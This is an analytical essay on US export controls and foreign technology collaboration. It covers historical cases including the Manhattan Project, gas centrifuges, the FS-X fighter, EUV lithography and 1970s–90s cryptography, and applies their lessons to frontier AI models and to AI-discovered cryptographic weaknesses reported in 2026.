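It is unclear what became of the rule. Miller & Chevalier did not include it among the changes they expected in the second half of 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security has updated its page on emerging technologies since August, but the newest Section 1758 control there is from December 2024. The page also omits the September 2024 controls, so the rule's absence is only weak evidence that it has stalled.

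The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another major rule in November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. That earlier rule would have controlled the weights of some models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS can evidently act quickly once it has decided what to control. The new rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

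### Thresholds, named items and letters

A government can define what it controls by setting a technical threshold, naming an item, or writing to a particular company. The Commerce Department used the last method, known as an "is-informed" letter, for two Anthropic models in June 2026.

| | Speed | Clarity | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | Slow to design, especially with allies | Good, if companies can measure the product reliably | Companies design products just below the line, or ordinary products later rise above it |
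| Named item | Slow through an international group, faster as a temporary control | Very good for a chemical, weaker for software | The control misses substitutes and new versions |
| Letter to a company | Very fast | Clear to the recipient, but other companies may not know about it | The control misses competitors, or disrupts a business without warning |

Controlling an item by name works well when the item cannot easily change. Palytoxin is a specific molecule, so exporters will still know in twenty years whether they have it. But software developers can rewrite a program so that it no longer fits the description. Names can also become obsolete as a field develops. The September 2024 rule deleted an entry for "neural network integrated circuits" because BIS had since created one for AI chips.

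Thresholds suit technologies that improve along a measurable path, as quantum computers seem to. They need regular revision, and officials should choose a measurement that a manufacturer cannot lower without making the product less useful. Connection speed proved a poor choice for AI chips because Nvidia could reduce it and still sell a chip that Chinese laboratories wanted.

Letters are most useful when officials have just discovered a risk and do not have time to define a whole class of products. They can also be very disruptive. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. A few months later the government agreed to license the sales, but the company had already taken most of the loss.

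A government can restrict one company by letter first and then replace the letter with a general rule. BIS did this in 2022, when it wrote to Nvidia about its most advanced chips in August and published a threshold for the whole industry in October. The letter stopped the sales while officials worked out the details, and the public rule then applied the same limits to competitors. If officials never write the general rule, one company may remain under restrictions that competitors with equally advanced technology do not face.

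## What happened when earlier technologies were developed with foreign partners?

A government that controls a technology also has to decide what to do about foreigners who are already working on it. The United States has faced this decision several times since the Second World War. It has cut off some partners completely, kept particular secrets from others, and let one foreign company into its national laboratories under certain conditions.

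### Why joint work passes on so much

The Defense Science Board's 1976 panel ranked 17 ways in which a company can pass technology to another country. The more actively the supplier took part, the higher the panel ranked the method. "Turnkey" factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, and technical exchanges with continuing contact. Engineering documents and consulting ranked lower, and sales brochures and trade exhibits came last.

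The panel put licences that came with a lot of teaching near the top of the ranking, those with some know-how in the middle, and those that only gave permission to use a patent near the bottom. The Defense Science Board therefore advised officials to judge an arrangement by how much know-how it transfers, whatever it is called.

Close contact works well because the learner can ask for something specific, try it, learn something new and ask again, often for several years. The panel thought this succeeded when the learner had a clear goal, enough money, competent people and good suppliers. Any foreign partner worth having in a difficult project is likely to meet those conditions.

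The panel judged co-development and co-production "highly effective" at transferring important technology. In co-development the partners exchange current design knowledge, and in co-production a partner learns the details of manufacturing. Neither appears in the panel's ranking, which reflects dealings with Eastern Europe; American companies used them more with Western countries and Japan. The panel admitted that its ranking was "obviously arbitrary", but its four subcommittees, each from a different industry, had come to very similar conclusions.

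Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) provides better evidence that personal contact matters. It is a sociologist's study of how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The laser was small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

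Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

The inventors did not know which details mattered, so better instructions would not have solved the problem. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A group that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. Another group filed its electrodes roughly into shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked.

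This makes it hard to write export controls, which have to specify what may not pass to a foreigner. If the engineers cannot tell which part of a visit was useful, officials have little chance of listing it in advance. Scientists can still withhold some information. They told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else, so visitors missed whatever they had not thought to ask about. This works less well with a partner who works on the project every day and will know what to ask.

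Collins studied one device and a few laboratories, and he accepted that someone might eventually build the laser from published instructions. Some scientists also needed less help than others. A British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians did, apparently while the Canadian work was still secret.

### The atomic bomb

British research helped start the American atomic bomb project. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb could be made small enough for an aircraft to carry. A British report the next year persuaded American officials to take the idea seriously. When Roosevelt proposed working together in late 1941, the British thought they were ahead and responded coolly. By early 1943 the Americans had overtaken them and were limiting what British scientists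 could see.

In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms of their cooperation on the atomic bomb in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They agreed to pool people and resources to finish the bomb sooner, and to avoid building the same huge plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully. The two governments would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of large plants. Churchill also accepted that the American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain should have after the war.

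Under the Quebec Agreement, neither Britain nor the United States could tell a third country about their atomic research without the other's consent. Britain had already made promises to French scientists who had brought their research there in 1940. According to Fandom's *Quebec Agreement*, a wiki article, Britain broke those promises when the United States objected.

In September 1944 the two leaders agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. The promise depended heavily on the two men who made it. After Roosevelt's death, according to a note in the State Department's published records, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War asked the British for a photocopy.

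In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it covered. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, summarises the dispute. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up its projects at home during the war and deserved help with its new ones. Truman replied that he had agreed to share only basic science, and would not have signed if he had thought it meant supplying designs for plutonium reactors. American officials also disliked the idea of such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

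Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing most atomic information with any foreign country. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements.

Britain could still bargain with uranium. From July 1946 the two governments split new supplies of ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it needed and the United States with too little. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States obtained most of the ore and agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as the McMahon Act allowed. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less than the British wanted.

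Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952. British scientists had helped design the American bomb, so the knowledge they lacked was mostly about building and running the plants that made the bomb material. Having to work this out alone probably delayed Britain by some years, though shortages of money and staff also slowed the project.

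The United States shut Britain out partly to keep the bomb from spreading, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, three years before Britain did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, had given Soviet intelligence detailed information about the design in 1945, so the McMahon Act came too late to stop him. His case is a good argument for careful vetting in joint projects.

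The United States and Britain resumed full exchange in 1958. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before and had now shown that it could build both atomic and hydrogen bombs without help, so the United States had less to protect by refusing. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik had also made Americans more interested in what their allies could contribute. Congress amended the law, and in July the two governments signed an agreement, still in force, that allows them to share weapon designs.

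The wartime Quebec Agreement also limited Britain's dealings with other countries. The arms-control institute SIPRI points out that the United States ended the cooperation promised in the agreement but still cited it in the 1950s when objecting to possible British work with France on uranium enrichment. By then, the 1948 arrangement had formally replaced the agreement.

### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for power stations or bombs. American scientists gave up on it during the Second World War because their machines were unreliable. Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, two scientists held prisoner in the Soviet Union after the war, then helped solve the centrifuge's main problems.

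The United States learned about Soviet centrifuge engineering from Zippe, a prisoner whom the Soviet Union released in 1956. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to the United States for a briefing in early 1957. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how he promoted the centrifuge around Europe and the United States. In 1958 and 1959 he worked on an unclassified centrifuge project at the University of Virginia.

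American officials began to worry about the gas centrifuge in 1960, when new studies suggested that about twenty countries could build a plant to make bomb material and that some might do it secretly. Burr (2015) uses declassified documents in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* to trace their response. They wanted to make the research secret, but the Atomic Energy Commission believed that West Germany had the world's most extensive programme, and Britain and the Netherlands had their own. If the United States alone imposed secrecy, its scientists would need security clearances while Europeans carried on freely.

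That July an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London, and all three governments were willing to cooperate. They depended on one another, because German law did not allow Bonn to classify research that was open in Britain or the Netherlands. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, warned that the Germans had already published a great deal, but he thought the unpublished know-how might still be worth protecting. The governments therefore concentrated on keeping new developments secret.

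News of the talks leaked to a trade newsletter in August, and in October the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make nuclear weapons. The campaign for secrecy had made the centrifuge better known, but West Germany and then the Netherlands classified their research anyway. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the controls could last but considered them "worth trying".

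The secrecy may also have slowed research. Wilhelm Groth, a German centrifuge scientist, told American officials that it would discourage investment. By the end of 1966, only 500 or 600 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older method of enrichment. This lowered the risk of leaks but left fewer people who could improve the centrifuge.

American and British engineers worked on the centrifuge together in the 1960s. *Hybrid knowledge* (Krige, 2012) finds that several years of face-to-face meetings made it hard to say which knowledge had come from which country. This became a serious problem when Britain decided to build commercial plants with West Germany and the Netherlands.

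Britain had political reasons for choosing those partners. Schrafstetter and Twigge explain in *Spinning into Europe* (2002) that its government hoped advanced technology would help it join the Common Market and weaken France's leading role in Europe. The United States supported the project as long as Britain did not pass on restricted American information. In the quarrel that followed, which Wellerstein summarises in *More on Centrifuge History* (2012), the British believed that they had designed their machine themselves, starting from Zippe's unclassified work. The Americans disagreed, and threatened to end all future nuclear exchanges unless they could check the British claim.

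Checking was difficult because engineers rarely record where each idea came from. Collins quotes a theoretical physicist who thought many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. Britain also feared that any American claim to the design would make it harder to compete with the United States in selling enriched uranium. The Americans eventually accepted the British design. If they had not, know-how that British engineers had helped create might have forced Britain to choose between its European partners and its nuclear relationship with the United States.

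The three European countries set up the joint company Urenco in the early 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working for a Dutch subcontractor on the project. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and his organisation later supplied equipment and designs to Iran. As Burr notes, the stolen documents were not enough to make Pakistan a nuclear power; Khan's associates also had to buy parts and equipment secretly from foreign suppliers. The joint project gave an outsider the chance to steal designs even though the partner governments had not broken their promise of secrecy.

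Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that tighter secrecy would have made much difference in the end. He concludes that nearly any country can now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and found that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The countries that failed seem to have run their research programmes poorly. Libya is his clearest example, with Iraq as a possible second, and he accepts that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

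Kemp recommends paying more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons. LobeLog's article on his work, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, predicted that the work would not settle an argument that had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. His dates also allow a more favourable view of the 1960 agreement, because if the barrier lasted into the 1970s, secrecy may have helped to gain ten years or more. McCone had expected controls to hold only "for a while".

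The European partnership did well commercially. By the end of 2012 Urenco had almost 30 per cent of the world market for enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and since 2010 it had operated a plant in New Mexico. When the last of the older American plants closed in 2013, the New Mexico plant became the only one enriching uranium commercially in the United States. Urenco keeps the know-how for designing and making its centrifuges in a separate company, owned jointly with the French nuclear industry, so a country can have a plant without learning how to build the centrifuges.

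### The FS-X fighter

The United States mainly feared the spread of weapons in the atomic cases, but in the dispute over the FS-X, a fighter aircraft for Japan, it was more afraid of commercial competition. Japan had planned in the mid-1980s to design the aircraft itself. The United States, which had a large trade deficit with Japan, persuaded it to develop a modified version of the American F-16 instead.

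The American and Japanese governments signed an agreement in 1988. Japan would pay for the development. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries would lead it, and General Dynamics, the maker of the F-16, would be the main American partner. American companies would do about 40 per cent of the development work. The United States would also receive any improvements that the Japanese made to F-16 technology, and could buy access to technology that was purely Japanese.

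Many members of Congress thought this was a bad bargain because they feared that Mitsubishi would use what it learned to build airliners and compete with Boeing. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement and obtained a similar share of the production work for American companies. It also decided to withhold some engine technology and the source code for the F-16's flight control computer. Congress voted for further restrictions, Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

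Japanese companies had already built several American fighters under licence and designed a smaller one of their own, and they were strong in radar and light composite materials. They wrote their own flight-control software, and the aircraft first flew in October 1995, six years after the United States withheld the code. It entered service in 2000 as the F-2.

Each F-2 cost about 12 billion yen, several times as much as an F-16, and Japan bought 94 instead of the roughly 130 it had planned. The missing source code added to the cost, but so did a new wing and the small number of aircraft. American engineers learned the Japanese method of making the wing from composites, and Lockheed, which had bought General Dynamics' fighter business, made some of the wings.

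The feared competition with Boeing never came. Mitsubishi spent about fifteen years developing a small passenger jet and cancelled it in 2023, largely because it could not get the aircraft certified. This suggests Congress overestimated how much a company can learn about airliners from a fighter project, but it is weak evidence either way on whether withholding the code was useful.

Japan is now developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy. When it chose them in 2022, it wanted to be free to modify and upgrade the aircraft itself, which is difficult without access to the software. Cost, timing and many other factors also influenced the decision, but the F-2 had given Japan some experience of depending on a partner that withheld the code.

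### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips. Researchers in Japan and the United States, including scientists at three American national laboratories, did much of the early work. When the American government stopped funding the laboratories' research, Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium in 1997 and paid about $250 million to continue it.

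The chipmakers also needed a company that could turn the research into a machine. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the market for lithography machines, and ASML, a Dutch company, was gaining on them. The remaining American manufacturers were much weaker. American officials and politicians did not want Japanese companies to profit from research in government laboratories, so Nikon and Canon did not join. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to do research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy many of its components there.

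ASML was already a capable partner. It had made lithography machines since the 1980s, worked closely with the German optics company Zeiss, and begun a European EUV project the year before. It later bought two important American companies, including Cymer, which made the light source. Even so, chipmakers began using EUV machines in mass production only in 2018 and 2019, about twenty years after ASML gained access to the American research.

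ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines. Nikon built experimental ones but never a commercial product. Its exclusion from the American programme may have contributed, although Nikon had also been losing customers to ASML in older kinds of lithography and had less money to spend. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC invested in ASML in 2012 to help it finish developing the machines.

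The United States gained a great deal of influence from this arrangement. China cannot buy an EUV machine, because the Dutch government let an export licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019 after American pressure. Washington can also threaten to restrict the important American components in the machines. But the influence over China was largely luck, since American officials in the 1990s had been worried about Japan. It also depends on the Netherlands, because the United States no longer has a company that could make the machines.

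Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light, though it had not yet made working chips. The Dutch government has less control over former employees' knowledge than over machine exports, which it can refuse to license.

### What exclusion delayed and what sharing bought

It seems easier to keep know-how from outsiders than to take it away from former partners. Britain tested an atomic bomb six years after the McMahon Act, and Japan flew its fighter six years after losing access to the source code, but Nikon and Canon never sold an EUV machine. One likely reason for the difference is that the engineers on the bomb and the fighter had already learned most of what they needed in a joint project or from earlier work under licence, while Nikon and Canon never joined the American programme.

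Money may explain the difference just as well. The British and Japanese governments were determined to have a bomb and a fighter, respectively, and were willing to pay far more than an ordinary customer, while Nikon needed to make a profit. A control that raises the cost of a project may be enough to stop a company but not a government that is determined to finish it.

None of these restrictions removed knowledge from people who already had it. Penney kept what he had learned at Los Alamos, and Zippe could still describe his Soviet work to others. The restrictions were better at withholding the next step, such as the design of a plant or a piece of software. Similarly, a laboratory that shuts out a foreign colleague can expect the colleague to miss later improvements but keep the earlier ones, and perhaps develop them elsewhere.

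Exclusion also harmed the country that imposed it. After the McMahon Act, the United States lost access to later British research and had to negotiate for uranium with a partner that now had a grievance. Britain and Japan each developed a capability that they might otherwise have left to the Americans.

Sharing technology worked best for the United States when the partner continued to need something from it. ASML needs American components, and the British nuclear programme has relied on American help since 1958. Such arrangements can last for decades because both sides would lose by ending them. They give the United States influence over what the partner sells to others, but they also let the partner object to American policy.

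Sharing also created opportunities for spies and thieves. Fuchs and Khan both had legitimate jobs in joint projects, and each did more damage than any of the partner governments. Excluding an entire country would have been a clumsy way to stop either man. Better vetting or smaller teams with less access to one another's documents might have worked, but both would have reduced the open contact that makes joint work productive.

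*From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from the Cold War record as a whole that export controls delay the transfer of technology but cannot prevent it permanently. Even delaying it requires allies' help, which is why the United States needed German and Dutch cooperation in 1960 and Dutch cooperation in 2019.

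### How much can four cases prove?

Four cases can show that something is possible, such as a partner catching up after losing access, but not how often it happens. These four are also unusual. Historians have written about them because they involved famous technologies and open quarrels between governments. A foreign partner that lost access and quietly gave up would have left far fewer records, so the cases probably make exclusion look less effective than it usually is.

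All the partners were rich allies with good engineers. A poorer country might have taken far longer than Britain to build a bomb alone, or might never have tried. The cases also provide little evidence of how a hostile partner would behave, because the United States did not knowingly develop any of these technologies with a rival.

Britain might have tested a bomb in 1949 with American help, or that help might have persuaded it not to build a separate one. Nobody can know which would have happened, so estimates of the delay depend on which seems more likely.

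The history of the centrifuge is the best evidence against relying on a few cases. Kemp looked at 21 programmes and found that many countries had developed centrifuges independently. Khan's theft from Urenco, a joint project, was important for Pakistan, but most of the countries did not learn that way. Looking only at that case would wrongly suggest that the technology spread because a joint project leaked.

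## When is research exempt from export controls?

Most academic research in the United States is exempt from the EAR, because the regulations exclude published information and fundamental research. Foreigners may receive exempt material without a licence, even if it concerns a technology that the government would otherwise control.

### Information that anyone can get

Section 734.7 exempts unclassified technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official online text, gives examples such as libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone may buy and posts on a public website. The exemption also covers an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to a foreign co-author or journal editor, if she intends it to become public once a journal accepts it.

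The rules on publication used to be stricter. *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information* (Cinquegrana and Shepherd, 1984), by two Justice Department lawyers, explained that submitting a paper to a publisher did not count as publication.

Authors generally don't need BIS's permission to publish. A company can therefore post an unclassified method online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, can read it, but may need a licence to email the same method to one engineer in Paris if it is unpublished. The distinction makes some sense, since a licence requirement does little once rivals can download the method.

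Published encryption software is exempt only if it meets extra conditions, and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun remain controlled even when they are on a public website. BIS could try to write a similar rule for AI models, though opponents would probably challenge it in court as a restriction on speech.

### Research that its authors intend to publish

Section 734.8 exempts technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A foreign student can therefore see a laboratory's results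 months before the paper appears. The exemption applies even if no journal ever accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

Research remains exempt if a sponsor briefly delays publication to protect a patent, or to check that the paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. The exemption ends if the sponsor can withhold the results themselves. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they also lose the exemption if they agree to limit the research team by citizenship. A university that excludes Chinese students to satisfy a cautious sponsor may therefore bring the whole project under the EAR and need licences for its Indian and French students too. The results can regain the exemption if the restrictions expire.

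The exemption does not cover equipment, nor does it cover controlled technology that someone brings into a project. If a chipmaker shares a secret manufacturing process with a university for study, foreign students may still need a licence to see it, even if they can freely read the results.

If researchers or their employer later decide to keep a result secret, it becomes subject to the EAR. The rule seems to apply only from that decision onwards, so a foreign colleague who learned the result a month earlier did not receive a controlled export.

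### Where the exemptions came from

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from open science. The Commerce Department made the organisers of a 1980 conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to Soviet-bloc scientists. The State Department asked universities to limit what some Chinese students could see, and several refused. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers due to be presented at an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about 100 of them.

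The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. After secret briefings from intelligence agencies, the Corson panel concluded in September 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of Western technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. It argued that the United States would stay ahead by doing research faster, which depended on scientists talking to one another.

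The panel recommended leaving most university research open and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. It accepted limited restrictions in a grey area between them, but only for research that met all of these conditions:

- The field is moving quickly, and little time passes between a scientific result and its use.
- The technology has a direct military use, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
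- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the panel wanted the sponsoring agency to see papers before publication but not have the power to block them. The agency could also bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project.

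In September 1985, President Reagan adopted a simpler policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government should classify the work. The directive is still in force, but it makes an exception for restrictions that Congress has written into law, so it does not override the export control statutes. The exemption in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is therefore still necessary.

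An advantage of classification is that officials must decide what is secret and tell the researchers. But it works poorly for private research. Cinquegrana and Shepherd pointed out that the government cannot classify information it does not possess or control. They listed other powers for special cases, including secrecy orders on patent applications and the Atomic Energy Act, which covers even basic research on nuclear weapons. NSDD-189 barely addressed private companies making sensitive discoveries with their own money, which was a rarer problem in 1985 than it is now.

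Cinquegrana and Shepherd also noticed a flaw in sorting information by its stage of development. The export rules exempted research and controlled the later work of turning it into a product. But information was controlled because of its value to an adversary, and a basic research result can be very valuable. They still thought it would be almost impossible to control everything that might one day prove useful.

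### Cryptography as a test

Cryptography is the best long-running test of these ideas, because a mathematical result in the field can have immediate military value. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced research in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a method that let two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed RSA, a practical system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

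In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to a professional society for engineers to warn that its members might be breaking arms export law by publishing cryptography research. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers were worried, so Hellman presented two students' papers at a conference himself, because the university could defend him more easily than the students if the government prosecuted. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. That year the Justice Department advised the White House that using the arms export rules to license cryptography papers would be unconstitutional.

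The NSA then tried persuasion, inviting researchers from 1981 to send it their papers voluntarily before publication. Many did, but the arrangement depended on everyone with a copy agreeing to cooperate. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at the company. Xerox complied, but John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it online.

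British intelligence had already shown the limits of complete secrecy. James Ellis, at the signals agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997 and made little use of them. Researchers in the United States, unaware of this work, published the general idea in 1976 and the RSA method in 1977. No one had leaked the British discoveries, so better security would not have kept the methods secret for longer.

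### Code in court

The government had more success restricting software. Until 1996 it treated most strong encryption programs as munitions, so exporters needed State Department approval. In the early 1990s the department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas.

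A federal judge agreed in 1996 that code was speech. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court then withdrew that ruling and agreed to rehear the case before more judges, but the government loosened the rules, so the rehearing never took place. In a similar case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but left open whether the government could justify its restrictions. These rulings give programmers a strong argument, but courts have not finally decided how far export controls on code can go.

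The government began relaxing its controls on encryption in 1996, when it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. In January 2000 the department let companies export most commercial encryption after a technical review. It also let programmers post source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits contributed to this change, as did software companies' loss of foreign sales and the growth of online shopping, which needed strong encryption everywhere.

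### What the encryption controls delayed

Export controls delayed the use of strong encryption more than the spread of knowledge about how it worked. In the 1990s Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption to Americans and a version with much shorter keys to everyone else. The American version was inconvenient to obtain, so most Americans also used the weak one. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using idle time on ordinary office and university computers.

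Foreign companies filled some of the gap left by American export controls on encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999. The American company RSA Security opened a branch in Australia that year and hired local programmers to develop software outside the American rules. In October 2000 the United States chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as its own new encryption standard.

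The controls probably helped American intelligence for some years, because many foreign users had weak encryption or none. The agencies that know how much the controls helped have not published the evidence. The weak encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

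Cryptography is unusually hard to control because a good mathematician can reproduce a result from a short paper. When Collins studied the gas laser, however, he met nobody who had built one from written instructions alone. AI research is harder to reproduce from a paper than cryptography, but easier than the laser.

### A paper, an open model and a trade secret

If a university group finds a way to train language models with half the computing power and is free to publish it, its foreign students can work on the method and read the results without a licence. They can stay on the project even when the research becomes important. But if an AI company supplies secret training code for the project, that code does not become exempt just because the paper will be public.

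If a developer posts a model's weights online for anyone to download, section 734.7 normally puts them outside the EAR. The weights must be available without restrictions on redistribution, so a licence that limits it might disqualify them. The weights are unpublished until they are released, so a developer who shares them early with one foreign partner cannot assume that they are exempt.

The fundamental research exclusion does not cover a training method that a company has decided not to publish, even if the work is as basic as university research and the researchers have written it up as a paper. The method is subject to the EAR, and whether a foreign employee needs a licence to see it depends on how the rules classify it.

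More AI research becomes subject to the EAR as companies keep more of it to themselves. A company that keeps a method secret may need licences to share it with foreign staff, whereas it would need none if it published the method. Few companies would publish a valuable method just to avoid paperwork, but the rule still favours openness when secrecy might protect the most lead time.

Some lawyers have considered whether section 734.7 could also help a company that sells access to a model without releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the section a "plausible out" for Anthropic from the June 2026 order, because it exempts widely disseminated software. It seems doubtful that this exemption covers the models themselves, because Anthropic's customers could ask Fable 5 questions but could not download its weights.

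Frontier AI comes closer to the Corson panel's grey area than most university research did in 1982. The field moves quickly, and companies turn new methods into products within months. The panel's condition about other sources is harder to meet, because Chinese laboratories develop strong methods of their own and publish many of them. Restricting an American method would make the most sense if Chinese researchers were unlikely to discover it independently soon.

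### New pressure on open research

Congress can restrict research without changing the EAR by attaching conditions to federal funding. In 2025 the House added the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with certain institutions in China and other "foreign adversary" countries, even on openly published papers. Many scientists objected, and Congress left it out of the final law that December. Neither exemption in the EAR would have protected these researchers, because the penalty was losing a grant rather than being refused an export licence.

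Cryptography became the main dispute again in late 2026, this time because of AI. In July, Anthropic had openly published two new attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one that weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another that applied to a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

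More sensitive discoveries followed. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

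*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had also asked the laboratories to pause this research. It says that it was unclear whether all of them did, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The joint statement did not announce a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

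The NSA may want tighter restrictions. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the agency was considering requiring security clearances for AI researchers who work on cryptography, and wanted to see new code-breaking discoveries first. Experts told Reuters that such a rule would probably force foreign employees off the work, including research they had written themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

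Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, makes a more careful objection. She supports withholding details of a dangerous weakness while people fix it, but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Her reasons are that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

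The joint statement partly supports her view. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third might do the same. But both companies have some of the strongest models in the world, and a laboratory with weaker ones could take longer. Even a short delay would give banks, governments and software companies time to replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. A pause could reduce the risk of theft in the meantime, but it could also leave defenders unaware of a weakness that someone else has found.

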